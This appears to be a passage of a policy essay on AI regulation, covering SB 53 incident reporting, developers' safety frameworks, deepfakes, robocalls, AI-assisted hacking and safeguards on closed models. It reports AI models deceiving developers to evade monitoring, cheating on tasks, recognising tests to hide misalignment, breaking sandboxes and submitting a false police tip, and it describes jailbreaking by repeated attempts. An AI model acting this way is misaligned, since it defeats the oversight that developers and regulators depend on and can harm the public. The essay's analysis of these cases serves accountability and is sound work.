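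SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI considers it far from clear whether the attack qualified. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect.

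The gap matters because such incidents aren't confined to one company. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers others at Google, Anthropic and Meta. California's suit also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If that is true, even subpoenas to a known company may not produce a complete account. A duty to report every sandbox escape and every unauthorised entry into someone else's system would at least give the state a clear breach to punish.

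A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In one of the cases Anthropic disclosed, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done no damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a shorter deadline would not have helped, but requiring developers to keep and review records of what their models do might have helped.

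Outsiders will find it hard to learn even from the incidents that developers report. CalMatters (2025) found that the public can't obtain SB 53 reports through records requests. The state will publish summaries from 2027, and companies can have trade secrets removed from what legislators see. Employees could fill some of the gaps, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed which workers the law protects.

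*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Regulating early risks locking in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed, so California trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives the state some power to check them. The paper also calls on California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, the law failed to capture the most informative accident of its first year.

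### Consumer products

Each unsafe chatbot conversation does its own damage, so harm to consumers adds up across conversations. When a developer improves how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers, the change reaches every user at once, so a rule can do a lot of good by changing the behaviour of a few large companies.

The frontier laws contribute little here, because a product can kill several people and still fall far short of the 50 deaths in SB 53's definition of catastrophe. Most enforcement has to come from consumer protection law and private lawsuits. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) mentions a suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a teenager's death from an overdose, and another by the state of Florida. These defendants can pay damages and change their products, unlike judgment-proof spammers, whom private plaintiffs don't bother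 to sue.

Companies that depend on returning customers also have their own reasons to behave well. The 89% of online retailers that honoured opt-out requests presumably had such reasons. The incentive is weaker when customers can't see the danger or like the feature that causes it. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may keep more of them. In such cases, a rule has to make the company do something its customers aren't asking for.

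### Promises that developers can rewrite

SB 53 holds developers to their own safety frameworks, so it can require no more than those frameworks do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to score 12 developers' frameworks just before the law took effect. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

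Nuclear power had decades to develop its methods, so low scores may be natural for a young industry. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, three times the median. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment. The scores measure what companies have put in writing, and their actual practice could be better or worse.

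A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how vague wording weakens enforcement. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment because OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

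Developers can also change their frameworks. SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change along with a justification. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and checked whether each developer's own account of a revision made clear what had changed. Where developers gave an account, they did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, though for about half of those they did mention the general type of commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling in the pace of AI research. It removed the figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

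Zhu also reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure makes the trend look worse than it was because it leaves out new commitments. Developers weakened, removed or moved 230 commitments, but they strengthened about 76 and added 173, a third of them in a single revision by Meta. The frameworks were therefore not simply shrinking, although these counts don't measure whether the new commitments matter as much as the old ones.

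A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Zhu's data contain no sign that this has happened. In revisions before SB 53 took effect, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. But revisions didn't become more open, as the share of unclear changes rose from 60% to 67%. With three revisions before and five after, neither difference means much. Zhu also relied on AI models for much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently.

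Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, which would take little effort. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, though not of its largest one. It has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the document it wrote to comply with SB 53, so readers can't check its published list of changes against them.

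### When lawful employers ignored an audit law

New York City's law on hiring algorithms gives reason not to assume that named companies will comply. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants have had to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and sex bias and publish the results. They must also notify applicants.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, even though all of them could be identified and located and had reputations to protect.

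The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might have read the definition narrowly, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty.

The city's own enforcers also had trouble identifying noncompliance. They reviewed 32 companies and found one case, but when the New York State Comptroller audited their work in 2025, its auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. With fines starting at $500 and so little chance of detection, employers risked very little by ignoring the law, and many otherwise law-abiding firms may have behaved like opportunists.

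Visibility probably explains much of the difference between these employers and the retailers in the FTC's test. Anyone can sign up for a shop's emails, unsubscribe and see whether the emails stop, but only the employer knows how it sorts applications. Frontier developers fall somewhere in between. A missing framework would be obvious, because there are few developers and a company's revenue leaves little doubt about whether SB 53 covers it. But the developer first decides whether a change to its framework is material, whether an incident is reportable and whether its tests were adequate. Those decisions are where a frontier law could fail as New York City's law did, and where the audits in the Illinois law could help most.

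### Obeying a rule without lowering the risk

The New York City law has a second weakness, which would remain even if every employer complied. An employer must calculate and publish how often its tool selects people of each sex and race, but the law doesn't require it to stop using a tool with bad results. An employer could comply and still discriminate, unless the published figures led to a lawsuit under other laws.

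Misalignment is harder to regulate because a developer may sincerely want to lower the risk and not know how. Ball notes that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and thinks they may never solve the problem perfectly. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe the results of current alignment methods as mixed. Models still mislead people, and some can recognise safety tests or conceal their misalignment. A law can require companies to use known safety measures, but it can't ensure that researchers discover the ones still needed.

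In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR examined how much a developer can currently prove. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

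Anthropic wrote a detailed report, let outsiders examine it and showed them confidential material, which is more than most current laws require. The result was still a guess that depends on limits to the models' capabilities, and those limits may not last. The review did give regulators a reason to distrust reassurance based on the public evidence alone, but this lowers the risk only if someone acts on it.

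Some misbehaviour is easier to measure. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to show how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

The companies behind these models are all large enough for SB 53 to cover, so the law doesn't explain the gap between the best and the worst. The rates for Google's two models differ almost eightfold, even though both fall under the same corporate safety framework. The spread also means that existing methods can achieve much lower rates. A regulator could plausibly require the developers with the worst results to approach the best, just as it might require a car maker to match its competitors' brakes.

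A maximum cheating rate would have drawbacks, though. Developers might train models to pass the test, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. *Position* (2026) argues more broadly that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. Even a low rate can also mean many failures. If a million real tasks offered the same opportunities to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios, a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases.

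Rules can still reduce the danger from a model that nobody knows how to align by limiting what its developer does with it. A company can keep the model off the internet, give it fewer permissions, delay its release or stop training a more capable one. A developer that breaks such a rule can't use scientific ignorance as an excuse. But these measures are a far greater burden than publishing a document, and a developer that takes them has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime.

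### Do rules help careless rivals catch up?

The perversity thesis is most persuasive when a rule slows careful companies. OpenAI told California that its improved security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. If only careful companies are slowed in this way, a careless developer at home or abroad may be first to build a dangerous capability. The careful companies would then have less time to prepare defences, for example by using their own models to find and fix software flaws before anyone can exploit them. Ball expects the practices of leading firms to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry, so careful companies that lost their lead would also lose influence.

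Regulation can address competitive pressure more easily among domestic companies than foreign ones. A company that slows down voluntarily loses ground to every competitor that doesn't, but a law that covers them all removes most of that disadvantage. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers' frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors are doing, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. A legal minimum would limit how far those standards could fall. The law can also cover foreign companies that want to sell to the country's residents, as the EU Act does, but it has little hold over a foreign developer that doesn't need those customers.

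For foreign rivals, much depends on the size of the lead and how much the rule slows the leader. Suppose the leading developers are *L* months ahead, and a rule reduces their speed by a fraction *s* while their rivals continue as before. The lead then disappears after

*L* / *s*

months. The figures below are invented.

| Initial lead | Rule slows leaders by 2% | By 10% | By 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
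| 3 months | 12.5 years | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| 12 months | 50 years | 10 years | 3 years 4 months |

Writing a framework and reporting incidents probably belong near the left of the table, because they occupy lawyers and safety staff more than researchers or computers. The objection works against such rules only if the lead is already close to zero. A requirement to stop training until a developer could prove its model safe would belong far to the right, or beyond it, because METR's review suggests that nobody can yet prove this. People who argue about "regulation" in general are often defending the first kind of rule or attacking the second.

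The formula makes two assumptions that could easily be wrong. It treats the rivals' speed as independent of the leaders', but rivals who copy the leaders' methods will slow down when the leaders do, so the lead will last longer. It also assumes that progress continues at a steady pace. If AI systems increasingly speed up the research that produces their successors, a short delay at the wrong moment could reduce the lead by much more than the table shows.

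Accidents cause delays too. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. A rule that makes a developer build those controls earlier may delay it less than it seems to, because part of the delay would have happened anyway.

Slowing a careful developer doesn't in itself speed up a careless one, but it shortens the time during which only the careful developer has the capability. That time is valuable if the danger comes from other people's misuse and the leader can use its head start for defence. It is much less valuable if the danger is misalignment in the leader's own model, because a developer that can't control what it has built gains no safety by building it first. The objection that regulation slows only those who comply is therefore stronger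 against burdensome rules meant to prevent misuse by outsiders than against precautions that stop a company's own models from causing a disaster.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the requirements OpenAI proposed could become a "moat" that protects it from new competitors, although he accepted that such protections might also be necessary. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by reserving its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so smaller and perhaps less careful firms will soon be able to build what only the largest can build today. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that companies and individuals who modify someone else's model can make it more dangerous, but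 are so numerous and varied that regulating them directly may be impractical. The paper recommends starting with the original developers, and adding narrow duties for those who modify models only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

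## What can law do about people who use AI for fraud, abuse and hacking?

Fraud, blackmail and hacking are already crimes, whether or not someone uses AI to commit them. If a swindler clones a voice to trick a victim, a second law against doing it with AI won't make him easier to catch. The futility objection is therefore strong against rules that only ban misuse, meaning harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI system. Ball also warns that rules on how people use AI can easily become onerous, and that even well-designed ones are not enough.

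A further rule can still help by settling whether an old law covers a new technique. It can also put a duty on somebody other than the offender, such as the website that hosts an image or the company whose computers a hacker targets.

### The fake Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received a recorded phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that people who voted in the primary could not vote again in November.

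The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how little the operation required. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. A street magician he knew made the audio for $150 with software from Eleven Labs, which sells AI voices. A calling company then placed 9,581 calls, which displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

On 8 February the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the existing federal limits on robocalls. The FCC did not need this ruling to punish Kramer, though it attracted attention as a response to the case. The agency fined him under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm, regardless of the call's content. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total to $6 million because the offence was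 so serious.

The ruling would probably have added little even if it had come earlier, because Kramer's message was a recording and the robocall limits already covered recordings. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold a live conversation, whose users might otherwise have argued that the limits did not apply.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He admitted creating the calls, but a jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. Juries don't explain their verdicts, but a law about elections and candidates left room for that defence in a way that the law on caller ID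 did not.

Three voters then won $22,500 in a civil suit after Kramer failed to appear in court. According to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, he said he would not pay them and has also refused to pay the FCC's fine. The FCC can't seize the money on its own, so it has to ask the Justice Department to sue for it.

Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the phone network, was a much easier target. WBUR (2024) reports that the FCC first sought $2 million from Lingo, which agreed to pay $1 million. Lingo also promised to check its customers more thoroughly and follow stricter caller ID procedures. Kramer's fine was nominally six times as large, but the settlement with Lingo was worth more in practice because the carrier needed the FCC's goodwill to stay in business.

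### Why investigators could find Kramer

The calls were traced to Kramer, although he had told the magician that nobody could trace them because they displayed a false number. The phone industry's tracing group identified Lingo as the first carrier, Lingo named the company that had sent it the calls, and that company named its affiliate's client, Kramer. The company's answer to the FCC's subpoena is dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls and 16 days before the magician told his story to NBC News. Kramer had emailed the audio, the list of voters and the false number to the calling company, and his father had paid the magician through Venmo, a payment app.

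Everyone in that chain was in the United States, and the companies kept records and answered subpoenas. The calls made national news within a day, and the FCC worked with the state, the Justice Department and a task force of 51 attorneys general, which is far more attention than most frauds receive.

Investigators have much less to work with when a caller abroad goes through a series of shell companies and steals $2,000 from one pensioner at a time. Call signing helps less than it should, since TNS (2026) reports that 17% of calls confirmed to have false numbers carry the top caller ID rating. Kramer's case shows that even after an offender is identified, a court must hold him liable and someone must make him pay.

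Fraud victims can get their money back without any of those steps if the law makes someone else repay them. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom swindlers trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to be careful about whom it accepts as a customer. The rule doesn't cover cryptocurrency or transfers abroad, so some swindlers will steer their victims towards those.

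The United States has moved more cautiously. In September 2026 the FTC asked the public whether it should update its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, or take other action, to address advertising practices that may help impersonation scams.

### Removing sexual deepfakes

Unlike stolen money, which a bank can return, an intimate image can't be taken back once people have seen it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 is meant to limit the damage by getting such images offline quickly. It covers images published without the consent of the person shown, including sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a real person.

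Publishing such an image is now a federal crime. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) describes a flurry of prosecutions by July 2026 and cites another report that raised serious questions about the cases. The more novel part of the Act applies to platforms. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to let people request an image's removal, and to take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), this duty covers most websites and apps that host users' content, and a platform can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

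The platform has the same duty whether the culprit is a classmate or an anonymous account on another continent. The victim doesn't have to know who made the image, and the police don't have to open a case. This is a considerable advantage over criminal law, which doesn't help a victim until someone identifies the offender and may not help much even then.

Compliance is also fairly easy to check, because victims can see whether an image is still on the platform. The FTC suggests that platforms give each request a tracking number. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), it tells victims to complain to the agency if a platform hasn't acted or responded after 48 hours.

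The Act's effect is hard to measure because platforms don't have to publish how many requests they receive or how many they meet on time. FTC complaint counts would be a poor substitute, for the same reason that they are a poor guide to the number of robocalls. A useful record would show what share of valid requests platforms met within 48 hours and how often the same image reappeared.

How much removal helps depends on when people look at the image. Suppose an image gets half as many views each day as the day before. If the victim discovers it after one day and the platform takes the full two days to remove it, seven eighths of the views will already have happened. If the image instead gets the same number of views every day for a year, removal after three days prevents 99% of them. The duty is therefore a weak remedy for an image that spreads through a school overnight, but a much better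 one for an image that would otherwise appear in searches for years.

A victim may also have to make a new request if someone crops the image or posts it on another site, because the duty to remove copies applies only to identical ones. Site operators who care least about the law are likely to be the slowest to remove anything.

Like other gatekeepers, platforms have a reason to be overcautious. The Act penalises them for leaving up an image they should have removed, but protects them from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Someone could exploit this to get satire or an embarrassing news photograph taken down.

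### Nudify apps and their suppliers

"Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer them. It wrote that the companies appeared to be breaking the Take It Down Act because victims had no way to request the removal of images from their sites, though it noted that this was not a formal finding. It did not challenge the tools themselves. A company could presumably meet the removal requirement by adding a complaint form and responding to complaints, while its customers went on making new images.

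Minnesota has gone further and banned nudify technology. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the ban, arguing that it violates free speech. Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt that people should shun nudify apps, but he considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. If the courts agree, the state will have to write a narrower one.

The problem extends beyond obscure websites to mainstream products such as Grok. Around the start of 2026, Grok would undress people in photographs, including children, at the request of users on X, the social network with the same owner. Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. According to Techdirt, police in some cases acted on reports that X had sent to the national clearing house for such material. These users were easy to find because they had accounts with a company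 that kept records. Victims are also suing xAI, Grok's developer, which is easy to sue for the same reason that OpenAI is.

The smaller nudify sites are harder to sue, but many depend on companies that are easier to sue. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 of these sites and found that 62 used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare. It also found Google's sign-in system on 54. In August that year, 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies and search engines to do more against sexual deepfakes. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, although both companies' rules forbid them. Both companies removed some of the apps after the group's findings.

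App stores are a promising place to block nudify apps because almost all phone users rely on Apple's or Google's. But a developer can resubmit a removed app under a new name, so Apple and Google would have to keep looking for these apps themselves instead of waiting for a watchdog to send them a list. Losing card payments should also hurt nudify sites, as it hurt sellers of pirated software, because both depend on ordinary customers. Neither measure stops someone who runs an image model on their own computer, since they need no app, account or payment.

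### Labels that deceivers leave off

The Take It Down Act depends on victims to recognise themselves and complain. A fake photograph of an explosion has no such victim, and a cloned voice on the phone has already deceived the listener before anyone can object. Several governments have instead tried to help the audience by requiring labels on AI-generated content.

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties |
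|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that provide AI generators, and people who publish deepfakes in the course of their work | Providers mark content so that software can recognise it; publishers disclose that a deepfake is artificial |
| California, SB 942 | Providers of image, video and audio generators with over a million monthly users | Put a hidden disclosure in the content, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool |
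| China's labelling measures | AI services and the platforms that distribute content | Services add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data; platforms check for hidden labels and flag content that they suspect is AI-generated |

China's rules took effect in September 2025. Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply in August 2026, although the EU gave generators already on the market extra time to add the marks. California's legislature also moved the start of SB 942 to August 2026.

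Rules on labelling AI-generated content, like the CAN-SPAM Act, mostly affect legitimate users. An advertiser or a film studio will label its work because it has a reputation to protect, but someone passing off a fake as real will choose a generator that adds no mark, or remove the mark afterwards. A screenshot removes a label stored only in the file's data, though marks embedded in the image itself are harder to remove.

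A label is therefore good evidence that content is artificial, while a missing label is weak evidence that it is real. If a share *a* of all images come from AI and a share *l* of those carry a label, then the chance that an unlabelled image comes from AI is

*a*(1 − *l*) / (1 − *al*)

Suppose that 30% of images come from AI and 30% of those are labelled. An unlabelled image then has a 23% chance of being AI-generated. If labelling rises to 90%, that chance falls to 4%. But if deceivers never label their fakes, the added labels are all on images that weren't meant to fool anybody, and all of the deceptive images are still unlabelled.

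Better labelling could even help deceivers if people start to trust whatever has no label. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. The effect may not be as large for AI labels, but governments that promote them should also tell people that a missing label is little evidence that content is genuine.

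Labelling rates were low before the European and Californian rules began. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and judged that 38% of them marked their output adequately. In 2025, Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on five large platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. Both baselines measure companies that could comply if they chose to, so the new laws could raise the rates substantially even if bad actors ignore them.

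The most valuable use of the technology may be to identify real content. A newspaper can sign its photographs so that readers can check where they came from, and a camera can sign each picture when it is taken. Honest publishers have a reason to do this even if the law doesn't require it. A reader who sees a shocking photograph with no signature has a good reason to look for another source, though the photograph may still be real.

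For the victims of sexual deepfakes, labels do very little. An image can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows that it is artificial.

### The rise in AI-assisted hacking

Official agencies in three countries reported a sharp increase in hacking in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) describes the tools as software that security professionals use to test their defences. Attackers combine this software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools work faster than people, try every possibility and cost little to run on a large scale.

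The best numbers come from Japan, where businesses report data leaks to the Personal Information Protection Commission. The daily averages below are based on the commission's totals, as reported in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
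| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports in October was about five times September's and 15 times the previous year's average. A change of that size is unlikely to be random, but reports don't measure attacks directly. The table counts reports by when companies made them, so some of the break-ins may have happened earlier. News of other companies' leaks may also have led more firms to check their systems. The totals don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, although *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, says AI tools powered many of the attacks.

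On 5 December, the FBI issued a public warning titled *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the term that a presidential order tells federal agencies to use for AI. The FBI says that the AI-automated attacks began by October at the latest and have hit several kinds of critical infrastructure around the world, as well as government and law enforcement. It does not say how many incidents there have been. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI also named no culprits and announced no arrests.

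The FBI's warning focuses on ARTEX, a free tool for testing computer defences. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers were abusing ARTEX within weeks of its July release, and that the tool disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A search of internet data from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and defenders, and the publicity may have attracted new users. Still, taking down the official copy didn't stop people from getting the tool.

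### Security duties for potential victims

The NCSC's most useful finding for lawmakers is that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses. Martin said established good practice could have prevented "nearly everything" the NCSC had seen. For example, an AI tool can now take minutes to find a forgotten password or access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The FBI recommends similar precautions, such as taking unnecessary systems off the internet, replacing permanent passwords for machines with short-lived ones and cutting off compromised accounts automatically.

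A law can require hospitals, retailers and city governments to secure their computer systems, even though it can't make a hacker in another country obey. Most of these organisations follow the law, and the rule doesn't depend on controlling hackers or their suppliers.

The benefit can be large even if attackers never give up. Becker's condition for an offence to pay needs two additions here, the chance *q* that an attempt succeeds and the cost *c* of making it:

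*q* × *g* > *c* + *p* × *f*

For a hacker whom no police force can reach, the expected punishment *p* × *f* is close to zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful break-in is worth $10,000 and an attempt costs $50. If 2% of attempts succeed, each one brings in $200 on average, well above its cost. If better security reduces the success rate to 0.2%, each attempt brings in only $20, and hacking loses money. If AI then lowers the cost of an attempt to $5, hacking becomes profitable again.

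Cheap attacks make security less of a deterrent, but it still protects organisations. If security cuts the success rate to a tenth, attackers would need ten times as many attempts to do the same damage. Even that may not be enough, because repeated attempts don't help an attacker find forgotten keys that an organisation has already deleted.

Security can also displace attacks onto less protected targets, as do-not-call lists displaced sales calls to people who had not registered. This probably matters less when automated tools are cheap enough for attackers to try every target, because one organisation's precautions then do little to increase the danger to others.

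Most organisations already have a reason to protect themselves, but when they fail, other people suffer some of the harm. The Japanese leaks exposed the personal data of 260 million people, counting some several times, and those people had no control over the companies' security. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) says that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed. A legal duty to maintain security makes sense when an organisation saves money by neglecting it and its customers suffer the consequences.

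Some evidence suggests that such a duty would help. The British government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic security, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. But part of the difference is probably because organisations that volunteer for a certificate are likely to be more careful anyway, so a law that forced careless ones to get it would probably bring a smaller improvement. "Nearly everything" also covers only the attacks that the NCSC knows about. Today's AI tools are noisy and easy to detect, so the centre may be missing quieter attacks that good practice would not have stopped.

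Many of the weaknesses that attackers exploit are visible from the internet. A regulator could search for them with the same kind of automated tools that attackers use, warn the organisation and check a week later whether it had fixed the problem. That is an advantage over New York City's law on hiring algorithms, under which outsiders couldn't tell who was complying. The regulator would still need an audit to find weaknesses inside the network.

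The burden of security duties would fall unevenly, because a bank has a security department while a village school may have one part-time technician. Fining a hospital after it is hacked takes money from an organisation already in crisis, and may encourage the next victim to hide an attack. Lawmakers would do better to impose most of the duties on large organisations and on companies that supply software to many small ones, because a single supplier can fix the same security flaw for thousands of customers. Other organisations could get free security scans and help fixing the problems found.

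Good practice may also have to change quickly. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping defenders find flaws, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, 2026, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Each repair protects only the organisations that install it, and publishing it can show attackers where other organisations are still vulnerable. Installing updates once a month may have been reasonable a few years ago. On 1 December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that advances in frontier models were changing the risk for all organisations. A legal duty to take a fixed list of precautions could soon be out of date, so lawmakers would do better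 to set deadlines for repairing known flaws and let a technical agency shorten them as attacks speed up.

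## How long can rules on AI developers keep dangerous capabilities from outlaws?

The hackers in the NCSC's November warning were using cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They had no direct way to obtain the strongest models, which run on the servers of a few frontier developers. These developers decide who may use their models and for what, so a law can require them to keep dangerous functions from people likely to misuse them. Eventually, though, someone else will build a model with the same abilities and let anyone download it. How much the rule achieves depends on how long that takes and on what defenders do in the meantime.

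### Barriers around a closed model

Customers use a closed model over the internet without holding its weights, the trained parameters that make it work. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that block requests and answers that look dangerous. The developer can also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, ban the worst users, and reserve the riskiest functions for customers it has checked. None of this helps if someone steals the weights, so the developer has to guard those too.

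Anthropic offers one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Pogorelec (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing code that exploits software flaws, and most biology research tasks. A weaker Claude model answers blocked requests, so a user whose harmless question trips a classifier still gets a reply, though of somewhat lower quality.

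Weaker models need safeguards as well. When Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published software flaws its models could rediscover, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. Opus 5.5, one of the company's ordinary models, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. A rule that covered only the top model would not require safeguards on a model with most of the same ability.

An imperfect classifier can still be useful if the developer also bans people who keep probing it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a classifier that stops one jailbreak, a technique for getting round safeguards, "in over 99% of cases". If 1% of attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes each account after ten attempts, the chance per account is about 10%,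 so the attacker will need around ten accounts, which is a real obstacle only if accounts are hard to get.

### What bans achieve

Accounts don't seem to be hard to get. Anthropic banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). This total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, so it is a poor measure of how many of the users were dangerous.

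Some of the bans were also mistakes. Users appealed 398,000 bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them, or about 11%. If the same share of all the bans were wrong, 1.2 million accounts would have lost access unfairly. The true number is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal than the owners of fake accounts, but some honest users must not have appealed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a better idea of what happens after a ban. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including suspected state spies, extortion gangs and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, and the hackers it detected had used its less capable models. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable was available for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

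Many of the offenders got around account controls:

- Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models, had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another set.
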